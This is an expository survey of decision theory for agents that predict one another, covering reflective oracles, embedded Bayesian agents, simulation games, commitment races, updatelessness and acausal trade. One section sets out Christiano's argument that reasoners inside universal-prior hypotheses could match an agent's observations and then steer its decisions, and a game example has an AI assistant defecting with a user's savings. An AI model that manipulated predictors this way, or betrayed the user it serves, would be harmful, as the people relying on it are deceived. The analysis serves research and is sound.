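Such a table exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Brouwer's theorem, which gives the prices in a logical inductor, does not apply here because it requires a continuous revision rule with one result, and the oracle's rule jumps from 0 to 1 as v(M) passes p. Kakutani's theorem allows several results for the same input, as long as every mixture of two results is also a result and the rule's graph includes its own boundary. For the program that outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, the graph of the second rule is the line v = 1 − r, and the graph of the first is a step at v = 0.5. The two graphs cross only at r = 0.5, on the vertical part of the step.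 If the oracle could not randomise, the step would have a gap there and the graphs would not cross.

### How the oracle leads to Nash equilibrium

An agent with two possible acts can find the better one by asking a single question. Let u₁ and u₀ be the utilities of what follows from act 1 and act 0, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that runs the world program once with each act and outputs 1 with probability

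(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

It then asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, which is true exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. If the acts are tied, the oracle chooses. E's runs of the world include the other agent's program, but that program makes only one call to the oracle, so the runs end.

Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies in this way, showing heads with probabilities a and b. Alice's expected payoff is b from heads and 1 − b from tails, so her E outputs 1 with probability b. She therefore shows heads if b is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. Bob's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − a, so he shows heads if a is below 1/2 and tails if it is above. The only consistent answers are a = b = 1/2.

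Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle produces it. The players are ordinary parts of the world program, whereas standard game theory treats them as separate from the rest of the world. The randomness in their choices comes from the oracle.

These agents count only the causal effects of their acts, so the oracle doesn't help them cooperate. In the helping game, payoffs range from −1 to 3. When they are rescaled to range from 0 to 1, helping is worse than refusing by 1/4, whatever Bob does. Alice's E therefore outputs 1, meaning "help", with probability 3/8. This is below 1/2, so she refuses, even against an exact copy of herself.

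### Worlds that contain equally capable learners

Leike and colleagues extend the method to agents that learn. They fix a reflective oracle and list every program that can toss coins and consult it. Each program represents a possible environment. Given the history of actions and observations, it returns probabilities for the next observation. If a program fails to halt, the oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so every program on the list gives a complete set of probabilities.

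Two results then solve the grain of truth problem. First, a program on the list produces the weighted average of all the list's predictions. Second, for every environment on the list, a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy by comparing the values of the available actions, as in the single-choice case. A world containing agents who use this list is therefore also on the list. AIXI lacked this property because no program on its list could compute what another AIXI would do. The new list also covers every computable policy.

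Having a grain of truth doesn't guarantee that the agents learn to act well. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob play matching pennies without knowing the rules or even that there is another player. Alice repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and Bob always shows heads. She wins two thirds of the rounds and he wins one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but both believe that any change would very probably leave them with a reward of 0 forever, so they never test this belief and never find out that it's wrong.

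The solution is for agents to explore more than they would under Bayesian planning. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the optimal policy for that environment. It does so for long enough to cover most of the weight it places on future rewards, and then picks again. For example, if each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the next seven steps carry just over half of the total weight. Sooner or later, Bob will sample an environment in which changing his strategy is worthwhile.

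Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use Thompson sampling over this list, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best reply converges to 1. This is true in any multi-agent environment that a program can compute. The result covers only situations that arise in play, so the agents may still respond badly in those they never reach.

The whole construction is *limit computable*, meaning that an algorithm can produce approximations that converge to it, as with the probabilities for arithmetic described earlier. The algorithm lists all possible questions in order. At stage k, it considers tables that answer the first k questions with probabilities in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such tables for the first ten questions. The algorithm runs programs for k steps to check whether a table already breaks the oracle's rules. It extends tables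 that pass and backtracks when no extension passes. Each table has only finitely many extensions, so the early choices eventually stop changing.

### Bayesian players in a known game

The 2016 paper also claimed that its list satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's original theorem, in which players know the game and play their best replies. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the paper neither proved this nor constructed the strategy set that the theorem requires. They do both, and show that the 2016 paper did not need to require players to know that the others are Bayesian.

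Their set contains every strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out. The main step is to find a strategy ζ in this set that can also serve as a player's beliefs about an opponent. For every strategy π in the set, there must be a constant c > 0 such that

ζ(moves) ≥ c × π(moves)

for every possible sequence of moves. A weighted mixture of all the strategies would satisfy this, but the usual simplicity weights don't add up to 1, and the program has to rescale them at each step. To do this, it needs the probability that its own finished predictions gave to the moves so far. It gets its own code by quining and asks the oracle for that probability, so it never has to simulate itself.

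If Bob's actual strategy has c = 1/1,000, then ζ gives any sequence of his moves at least a thousandth of its true probability. Alice therefore loses at most about 10 bits more than if she had known his strategy from the beginning, by the earlier bound on prediction loss. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if every player uses ζ as their beliefs about the others and plays a best reply, then with probability 1 their play eventually stays close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. The only source of randomness in their decision rule is the way the oracle breaks ties.

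Nachbar's result does not apply here because the set violates his third condition. The set contains a strategy that, in round t, determines what the tth program on the list is more likely to do and does the opposite. No deterministic strategy can match it in every round, because any deterministic strategy comes from some program on the list. If that program is the 50th, the two strategies are certain to differ in round 50.

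Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because the theorem allows only payoffs that a program can compute, which excludes arbitrary random real numbers. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle has enough influence on the mixture, through the programs that don't halt, to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. This answers the objection, but the result then depends on the oracle producing exact ties.

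The theorem for unknown games covers *extensive-form* games in which each move can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the players may see only part of it. The game doesn't have to consist of repeated rounds. Players who use Thompson sampling don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

### Agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to an agent that is uncertain about its own future behaviour. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts how it will behave later and picks the best next action given that prediction, rather than planning all its future actions. Suppose Alice can pay 1 today for the chance to win 3 tomorrow by making the right choice. Paying is worth 0.8 to her if she expects to choose correctly with probability 0.6, but −0.1 if she expects to do so with probability 0.3. Misjudging her future behaviour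 can therefore be enough to make her decide wrongly today.

Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's list of policies includes its own, but didn't construct one. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a list. This doesn't fully establish that Self-AIXI converges to optimal planning, because the proof also requires the agent to behave reasonably in situations it doesn't reach, and nobody has shown that it does for any particular list.

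Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, whereas Meulemans and colleagues combine them. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* consider *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. When such an agent acts, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, and this can change how it expects other agents to act.

Suppose Alice considers four universes in the helping game. The universe where both agents help and the one where both refuse have probability 0.4 each, and the two where only one agent helps have probability 0.1 each. These probabilities match the prices in the earlier market example, so p is 0.8, q is 0.2, and Alice helps. If she kept separate beliefs about herself and Bob, she would use 0.5 for both p and q, and refuse.

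Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection by comparing the probability w(λ) of a universe with the product of the probabilities of its two parts, the agent's policy π and the environment ν:

S(λ) = log [w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν))].

With logarithms to base 2, the universe where both help has S = log(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. The universe where only Alice helps has S = log(0.1/0.25), or about −1.32 bits. The average over all four is 0.28 bits. If S is zero for every universe, an embedded agent behaves just like an ordinary one.

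They argue that these connections follow from Occam's razor, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They prove that under a prior based on program length, the average of S is always positive. But a positive average may not be enough for cooperation. If each universe where the agents match has probability 0.255 and each of the others has 0.245, the average is positive, but p − q is 0.02, far below the required 1/3.

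Weighting universes by program length may not be enough to make Alice expect Bob to resemble her. Suppose Alice's program takes 1,000 bits to write down, and specifying that Bob runs the same one takes 5 more. The universe with two copies has a weight of 2^(−1,005), while a universe with a particular unrelated 1,000-bit Bob has a weight of only 2^(−2,000). But there are up to 2^1,000 such Bobs, so their total weight could be 2^(−1,000), 32 times that of the copy. In that case p − q is about 1/33, and Alice refuses unless she has other evidence that Bob resembles her.

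### Embedded equilibria

The embedded approach also needs a grain of truth, but now the true universe includes the agent itself. Changing the agent's prior may change what it does, and so change the universe that the prior has to include. Predicting actions and observations together is not enough to solve this. Meulemans and colleagues describe Joint AIXI, which predicts both using an ordinary universal prior, but that prior does not include the agent's own behaviour.

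Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions. One uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses a new device called a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses can include programs that consult the predictor itself. This lets it make consistent predictions about universes whose agents all use it. They prove that such a predictor exists.

If the agent's prior gives positive probability to the true universe, its predictions of its own and others' actions converge to the true probabilities. The paper introduces two kinds of equilibrium to describe how such agents eventually behave. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent plays a best reply given its own beliefs about how others' behaviour correlates with its own. An *embedded equilibrium* instead uses the actual similarities between the agents and a shared way of evaluating actions they don't take.

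The table shows what the agents converge to. In the general setting, the agents might not see each other's actions or know the rewards, and they converge to *correlated* equilibria, a weaker notion that allows their actions to depend on one another.

| | Repeated game | General setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Bayesian agents** | ε-Nash | Subjective correlated ε-equilibrium |
| **Embedded Bayesian agents** | Subjective embedded ε-equilibrium; embedded ε-equilibrium under further conditions | Subjective correlated embedded ε-equilibrium |

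Copies playing a single-round prisoner's dilemma can cooperate in an embedded equilibrium, but not in a Nash equilibrium. In the paper's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An embedded agent believes the other player will cooperate with probability p if the agent cooperates and q if the agent defects. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has 1 + 2q, so the agent cooperates if p − q > 1/2. For exact copies that know they are copies, p − q is 1, so they cooperate.

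This cooperation depends on the choice of decision theory as well as on accurate prediction. Meulemans and colleagues have their agents condition on their own acts, as in evidential decision theory, because this opens up new ways to cooperate and because it matches how current AI models work, which is by estimating conditional probabilities. Someone who agrees with Lewis would accept the predictions and still refuse to cooperate, as the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues do.

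Convergence to a subjective equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that similar agents will cooperate. The theorem guarantees accurate predictions only for the actions an agent takes, so if Alice and Bob always refuse, Alice's estimate of p may stay too low, as it can with a logical inductor.

### Which oracle, and who shares it

Reflective oracles allow consistent mutual prediction by giving the agents far more knowledge than any real agent has. Alice can ask the oracle about a program that computes any digit of π and get the right answer at once. If Bob always halts, she can also find the probability of any of his actions to any precision, even when he is reasoning about her. She can do the same for her own beliefs. The oracle therefore removes the logical uncertainty that made Bob hard to predict.

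Limit computability brings the oracle closer to real computation, but an agent with a deadline can't use it to determine when to trust an answer. The convergence theorems for play also provide no general bound on how long the agents will take to get near equilibrium.

Even with unlimited computation, the definition doesn't determine a single oracle. Suppose the two earlier programs, which each help if they expect the other to help with probability above 1/2, can ask the oracle. Besides the two outcomes already described, a third is now consistent, in which each helps half the time. A reflective oracle could produce any of the three, and the definition doesn't favour the one in which both help. Someone must still choose an equilibrium, and whoever chooses the oracle makes that choice for the players.

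The agents' list also depends on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues note that an oracle can assign any values to the missing probabilities of programs that never halt, so any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. Every oracle's list includes the distributions that ordinary programs can estimate, but it isn't known whether the lists have anything else in common.

Alice and Bob therefore need to share an oracle. Suppose Alice has one that makes both programs help, and Bob has one that makes both refuse. Each oracle is consistent when both programs use it. But if each player consults their own, Alice helps and Bob refuses, so she gets −1 and he gets 3. Alice made no reasoning mistake, and more computation with her oracle wouldn't help her.

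Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. The assumption is easiest to accept when one agent uses the oracle to predict both itself and its environment, because it then doesn't have to agree with anyone else on which oracle to use. They expect the convergence results to hold in this case even if the real environment never consults an oracle, provided that environment is on the agent's list. They also speculate that members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle. If Alice and Bob have no common history and no contact, each has to work out which oracle the other would use.

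## When a more detailed model of another agent gives a worse result

When Alice could tell mirrors from refusers, her expected payoff rose from 0.5 to 1. If the world stays the same whether or not an agent looks, free information never lowers the agent's expected payoff, because the agent can always ignore it and act as before. But if Bob knows that Alice will look, he may choose differently, and she can't undo that by ignoring what she sees.

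### Paying to simulate the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn what the other will do, and then plays a best reply. One of its examples has the following payoffs, with Alice's listed first.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
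| **Alice plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob plays left, which is better for him whatever Alice does. She replies with down and gets 2, while he gets 1. Suppose someone pays Alice a little to simulate Bob, so that she always does. She will then see his move and answer left with down, which gives him 1, or right with up, which gives him 2. He therefore plays right, and Alice gets only 1. Playing down anyway wouldn't help her, because it gives her 0 when he plays right.

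If simulating Bob reduces Alice's payoff by 0.1, the old outcome is still an equilibrium, but there is also a new one. In it, Alice simulates half the time and otherwise plays up, while Bob plays right 95% of the time. Her average payoff is 0.95 and his is 2. Alice would be better off if Bob knew that she couldn't simulate him.

Simulation can also help both sides. In the paper's main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, it takes all her savings, and Bobble gains $150,000. With no way to check what it will do, Alice expects it to defect and walks away, so neither gains anything.

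Bobble then shares part of the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and find out what it will do. Simulating every time can't be an equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate, Alice would save the fee by trusting it blindly, and Bobble would gain by defecting. In the new equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. In thousands of dollars, blind trust gives her 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25, and simulating gives her 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25. Bobble expects 25 from cooperating and 150/6 = 25 from defecting. Both do better than if Alice walks away.

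A lower fee would not make Alice simulate more often. She simulates 5/6 of the time because that rate leaves Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble doesn't pay the fee. At a fee of $1,000, Bobble defects only 1% of the time and Alice expects $23,750. If the fee is above $20,000, simulating is no longer worthwhile and this equilibrium disappears. At any positive fee, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble nearly always defects and Alice walks away without simulating.

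Kovařík and colleagues prove that in typical games where the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the simulated player, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. In zero-sum games, simulation benefits only the simulator. It hurts both players when the simulated player cooperates only if it can keep something private. Suppose Bob can join Alice in a venture worth 2 to each of them, but joining also means playing matching pennies with her for a stake of 3. Without simulation, wins and losses at matching pennies average to zero, so each expects 2. If Alice can give up 0.3 to simulate Bob and learn which side of the coin he will choose, he loses 1 overall whenever he joins and she simulates. In equilibrium, he joins one time in ten and she simulates two times in three, so he averages 0 and she averages 0.2.

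### When the simulation reveals only probabilities

Bobble's program might also use randomness that Alice can't predict, so that simulating it tells her only how likely it is to cooperate. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines this case. If the program cooperates with probability x, trusting it is worth 25x − 100(1 − x) thousand dollars to her, which is positive when x is above 0.8. Bobble can therefore submit a program that cooperates 81% of the time, and Alice will still trust it after simulating it. But trusting it is then worth only $1,250 to her, less than the $7,000 she paid for the simulation. She does better not to simulate, and both again get nothing.

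Kovařík and colleagues prove that this weaker form of simulation can't help in any game where the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. It can help if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. In one of their examples, full trust earns her 20 if Bob's robot cooperates and costs her 100 if it steals, while partial trust earns her 10 or costs her 25. The robot can't tell which she has chosen. If it cooperated less than about 88% of the time, she would switch to partial trust, which pays Bob less, so he has a reason not to go below that rate. In equilibrium, he mostly submits a robot that cooperates at that rate and occasionally one that always steals. Alice either simulates or trusts partially without simulating, and if simulation is cheap, both profit.

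### An agent that can compute its predictor

Alice can decline to simulate in these games, but the agent in the problem called *agent simulates predictor* can work out the predictor's choice and cannot avoid using it. The setup is Newcomb's problem, with a possible 1,000,000 in the closed box and 1,000 in the other, except that the agent has far more computing power than the predictor.

1. The agent computes the prediction, and from then on treats it as a fixed fact.
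2. If the closed box is full, taking both boxes gives 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gives 1,000 instead of 0. Either way, the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow steps 1 and 2. It expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the closed box empty.
4. The agent gets 1,000.

For the same reason, Alice would refuse in the helping game if she could run Bob's program to the end.

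In the discussion below his post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), cousin_it listed this among the open problems for updateless decision theory. Existing versions of the theory failed on it because they had "no concept of 'stop thinking'". Vladimir Nesov objected that the predictor's prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision, so losing to it should be no more surprising than losing to a rock that always predicts two boxes. Thirteen years later, Wei Dai replied in the same discussion that the predictor does reason about the agent, using the general fact that an agent of this kind will simulate it and then respond to the result.

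*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* uses agents that search for proofs to show that computing power alone doesn't cause the failure. In the losing case, the agent has unlimited time but uses only the axioms of Peano arithmetic. The predictor has limited time but uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which imply that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent can trace the predictor's whole run, so it learns what is in the box and takes both boxes. The predictor finds a short proof that the agent will do this.

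In the winning case, the agent and the predictor swap methods. The agent has too little time to trace the predictor's run, but its stronger axioms imply that the predictor's proofs are sound. It can therefore give a short proof that the box is full exactly when it takes only that box, so it takes only that box. The agent does better by trusting a general argument about the predictor than by knowing the details of its run. A commenter noted that in the losing case the agent's axioms don't show that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that taking both boxes is the right response to what the agent knows.

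A game in which two players divide $10 shows how a weaker player can exploit this. Each player writes down a demand and gets that amount if the two demands total at most $10. Otherwise both get nothing. Two equally powerful agents might settle on $5 each. But a human facing an agent that can simulate him can demand $9. The agent foresees this demand, and its best reply is to ask for $1.

### Commitment races

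When both players can predict each other, each wants to be the one who demands $9. The game of *chicken* has the same structure. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve first. The following payoffs are close to those in Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness*.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
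| **Alice dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Alice finds out, by observation or computation, that Bob has committed to daring, her best reply is to swerve, which gives her −1 and him 0. If Bob can predict this reply, he has a reason to commit. She would do better to commit to daring first, without looking at what he has done. If he then works out her commitment, he will swerve.

Let k be the probability Alice assigns to Bob having already committed to daring without looking at her. If she commits to daring, her expected payoff is −10k. If she stays flexible, she gets −1, because even if Bob hasn't committed, he will predict that she will swerve, and so he will dare. She therefore commits if k is below 1/10. If Alice and Bob each assign a probability of 0.05 to the other having already committed, each expects −0.5 from committing, which is better than −1, so they both commit and get −10.

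*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a general danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents give in to any commitment they have learned about, so each gains by committing before it learns of the others' commitments. An agent is first if it commits before working out the other's commitment, regardless of clock time, so an agent that has thought less can be ahead. Agents therefore have an incentive to commit early, while they know little, even though both would be safer if both thought for longer.

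Alice and Bob can't both wait for the other's decision before making their own, because then neither decision could come first and they would be back in the endless regress. At least one of them has to settle on an act, or on a rule for choosing one, without knowing the other's. In chicken each wants to commit first, and in matching pennies each wants the other to, so in either game they can't both get the position they want.

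A commitment made early can cause damage even when it seems fair. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that commit to punishing anyone who asks for more than a fair share, and then discover that they define fairness differently. Suppose Alice and Bob can divide 20 between them, but Bob has no use for more than 10. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 10. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, so Alice gets 13.3 and Bob gets 6.7. If each has committed to the rule that favours them, their demands add up to 23.3, and they fight because each sees the other as a bully.

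One objection is that a capable agent would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit before they become that capable. Another objection is that people rarely get into such fights. But a program may be able to bind itself by changing its own code, whereas people can't bind themselves at will. Kokotajlo was not certain that this is a big problem. The chance of a crash depends on the agents' initial beliefs about each other. In the example above, both would have stayed flexible if each had thought the other more than 10% likely to have committed already.

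### Choosing a policy before finding out

An updateless agent avoids some of these losses because it doesn't reconsider its policy after each discovery. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, it could adopt the policy "take only the closed box, whatever the simulation shows". The predictor would foresee this and fill the box, and the agent would get 1,000,000. But to adopt the policy, the agent has to judge it as if it didn't yet know the prediction, even though the prediction follows from code it already has. So it must be updateless about logical facts as well as observations.

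Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, illustrates the difference with a bet called *counterfactual mugging*. Someone tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they pay the agent $1,000, provided the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. Once the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on the result has no reason to pay. The bet can also depend on whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even, instead of on a coin. An agent that has worked out the digit can no longer give both cases equal weight, unless it somehow keeps using its earlier beliefs.

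Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, explains why this is hard. In the standard models, an updateless agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only from observation, so it can write out a complete policy that its later selves follow without thinking. An agent that is still learning logic can't do that, because its later selves will understand things that it doesn't. Instead, it has to choose a complicated program that will be more capable than it is, and hand control to that program.

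*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried instead to find a source of probabilities that would stay uncertain about the digit. It used a predictor that favours sequences with short descriptions. But the digits of π have a very short description, so after enough of them the predictor gives almost no weight to a sequence that follows π for a long time and then departs from it. It therefore puts nearly all its probability on one value for the digit that it was supposed to leave open.

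An agent that chooses a policy early may overlook important possibilities, even if it has a suitable source of probabilities. In an example from Macé and colleagues, Alice has considered only Bobs who predict her. She decides always to dare, expecting Bob to swerve. He dares anyway, and it occurs to her that he may be a reckless Bob, who dares whatever she does. A *closed-minded* Alice keeps to her policy, and crashes if he is reckless. An *open-minded* Alice asks what probability she should have given to reckless Bobs at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If that probability is 0.2, always daring had an expected value of −2, compared with −1 for swerving when he dares, so she swerves.

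A calculating Bob can exploit Alice's open-mindedness by daring in order to make her aware of reckless Bobs. She then swerves and gets −1, while a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against this Bob. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no policy can both be the best by the agent's improved beliefs and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They define a version for each aim and prefer the first, which an opponent can sometimes exploit. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that Abram Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the wider aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

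Soto doubts that any such scheme removes the trade-off. Alice can respond well to a fact about Bob if she lets her action depend on it, but he may be able to use her response against her, and ignoring the fact may leave her with a bad action. Learning everything and choosing afterwards what to use wouldn't solve this, because that choice would depend on what she had learned. She has to decide which facts to respond to based on her beliefs about the others, before she has improved those beliefs.

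Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it reacts to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this but said that agents with different prior beliefs will still choose different ways of reacting, and these may clash. In the chicken example, Alice and Bob can both know everything about the game and still crash, because each assigned a probability of 0.05 to the other having committed.

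Another reader suggested that agents should update on what they compute but not on what they observe, since they would then have no reason to avoid thinking. The reader was willing to accept that such agents would give up the gains from bets on digits of π. Soto worried that others might not follow the same rule and could then exploit agents that did.

Greater intelligence may not help either. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself, and Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy. Agents that are better at finding agreements are also better at finding ways to get a larger share, and it is unclear which ability grows faster.

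*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent can resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author added that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw. The author then claimed only that the method could prevent a disaster if both sides had raced to commit and their demands overlapped slightly. The next section covers a different approach, in which agents coordinate through a computation they both agree to follow.

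### Hypotheses that contain reasoners

Adding detail can also do harm when the agent is only trying to predict its surroundings. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this could happen with the *universal prior*, which AIXI uses to weight programs by their length. Some short programs generate enormous worlds, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. Those beings could work out that agents elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and try to influence those decisions.

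To do so, they would write a sequence of data to some easily specified part of their world. A program that runs their world and prints that sequence is then one of the agent's hypotheses. They would first make the sequence match what the agent observes, since otherwise the agent would drop the hypothesis. When the agent faced an important decision, they would switch to predictions that lead it to act as they want.

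Whether this works depends on how much weight such programs have. Suppose the agent's actual world takes 300 bits to specify, and picking out the agent's observations within it takes 200 more, so the correct hypothesis is 500 bits long. Suppose the other world also takes 300 bits, but its inhabitants put their data in a place that takes only 50 bits to specify. They must also guess whom to influence, and if they pick at random from 2¹⁰⁰ possible users of the prior, they pick this agent with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which adds another 100 bits. The total is 450 bits, so the misleading hypotheses start with 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the correct one.

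The numbers are invented to illustrate where the advantage would come from. The inhabitants can choose a simple location, while nobody chose the location of the agent's sensors for its simplicity. The inhabitants also shorten their list of candidates by considering only users with important decisions to make. But if that list had 2²⁰⁰ entries, the honest hypothesis would be ahead by a factor of 2⁵⁰ instead.

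The earlier guarantee limits the agent's prediction errors. If the honest hypothesis predicts perfectly and starts with about 2⁻⁵⁰ of the total weight, the agent's total loss is at most about 50 bits. So it can assign a probability below one half to what actually happens at most about 50 times. But one of those times could come at a decision it can't reverse. The inhabitants might also mislead the agent without making a prediction that turns out false. They could predict a disaster after every act except the one they want. If the agent then chose that act, it would never test the other predictions.

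The argument is weaker for agents with limited computing power. The universal prior doesn't count running time, so a program can simulate a whole history of evolution without losing any weight. If a prior instead halves a program's weight for each doubling of running time, a program that needs 2³⁰⁰ steps loses 300 bits. This also penalises an accurate hypothesis that simulates the agent's entire universe from the beginning, so the most probable hypotheses are likely to be coarse models of the agent's immediate surroundings, too simple to contain reasoners. But a time penalty doesn't guarantee that reasoners are excluded, because a program might contain something that reasons about the agent without simulating a whole world.

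The inhabitants also need a motive to influence the agent, and they would have none if they could predict that it would ignore them. But to ignore them, the agent has to distinguish their hypotheses from unmanipulated ones that have made the same predictions so far, and doing that may require working out what the inhabitants want. As in the game of chicken, the agent might do better to commit to a policy before examining the hypotheses that closely.

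Some would deny that the agent is making a mistake. If its prior puts most of the weight on worlds whose inhabitants produce the agent's data, then by its own standards the agent should believe that it probably lives in one of their simulations, and their predictions may be right. This argument defends the agent's consistency, but it doesn't help someone who built the agent to predict an ordinary world and finds that it gives that world a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

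No one can settle the matter by calculating the weights, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every sequence, and because those lengths depend on which universal machine the agent uses. A machine with a short instruction for the agent's physics would favour the honest hypothesis, but whoever chose that machine would already need to know a good deal about the agent's world.

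## Coordination between agents in separate worlds

In the earlier sections, Alice could reason about Bob using his code, his past moves or a shared oracle. Suppose now that she has none of these. Bob, if he exists, lives so far away that no signal can ever pass between them, and Alice knows of him only as an inhabitant of one of the worlds she considers possible. Some writers argue that the two can still help each other through *acausal trade*, in which each agent predicts what the other wants and provides it, expecting the other to do the same.

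### Helping someone who will never know

Such a trade makes sense only for agents who care about what happens in places they can't reach. Suppose Alice wants forests to exist and Bob wants music to exist, no matter where. Alice's world has so much forest that more would add little, so she can give up something worth 1 to her to produce music worth 3 to Bob. Bob's world has plenty of music and room for trees, so he can do the same for her by growing forest. These are the payoffs of the helping game, but neither agent will ever find out what the other did.

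Armstrong's *Acausal trade* describes the simplest case, in which agents sit in separate rooms and never meet. Each agent exists with some probability, acts only in its own room, and may give up some of what it wants in order to provide what another agent wants. Armstrong leaves out infinite universes, how to compare one agent's utility with another's, and negotiation over the gains from trade.

Alice has less reason to help if she doubts that Bob exists. Suppose he exists with probability e and, if he does exist, helps with probability p when she helps and q when she doesn't. She then helps when 3e(p − q) > 1. At e = 0.5, p − q has to exceed two thirds, compared with one third when Bob is certain to exist. If e is below one third, helping isn't worthwhile even if Bob would be an exact copy of her.

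Alice might try to simulate Bob, who would be simulating her, but she has no description of him, only an enormous list of possible agents. Critics of one-to-one trades add that for every agent who would reward her for making music, there may be another who would reward her for silence. Oesterheld, Nesov and Critch have each proposed a way for her to coordinate without a detailed model of any particular agent.

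### Kinds of agent and how common they are

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies Douglas Hofstadter's idea of *superrationality* to agents in distant parts of a very large universe. In an example of the idea, twenty people each receive a letter and answer C or D. Each C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each player gets $38 if all send C and $5 if all send D. They learn from the letter that the organiser chose them because they think alike about such problems. A player who treats her own choice as evidence about the others' choices sends C when 38(p − q) > 5, where p is the probability that any other player sends C if she does, and q is that probability if she sends D. A gap of 0.14 between p and q is therefore enough.

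One player's choice remains good evidence about the others' even if the players differ in many ways, as long as the differences don't affect how they reason about the game. Oesterheld's examples of such differences include a forgotten childhood memory, more skill at basketball, and a letter printed in another font.

Knowing more can even harm the players. In another version of the game, a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will send D. Her choice now gives her almost no new evidence about theirs, so she sends D as well. The others have received similar predictions and reason in the same way, so the predictions come true. Oesterheld concludes that the less a player knows about the others' choices, the more evidence her own choice can give her about them.

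In the helping game, Alice can therefore group the possible Bobs into kinds. Suppose she thinks 50% of them reason about such games much as she does and match her choice with probability 0.9, 20% always help, and 30% always refuse. The probability that Bob helps is then p = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.65 if she helps and q = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.25 if she refuses. The difference is 0.4, so she helps.

To get this far, she needed to know how common agents like her are, how closely their choices match hers, what they want, and that providing it would take 1 from her and give them 3. She could leave out Bob's code, his location and the history of his world. She also didn't need the split between Bobs who always help and Bobs who always refuse, because it changes p and q equally.

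The agent who helps Alice doesn't have to be Bob. Oesterheld's online post *invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse wide* explains that an agent may help someone who can't help it back, because this makes it more likely that others in a similar position will help the agent. Alice might help Bob, Bob might help Carol, and Carol might help Alice. None of them has to check what the others did, just as a player facing her own copy doesn't have to check what the copy did.

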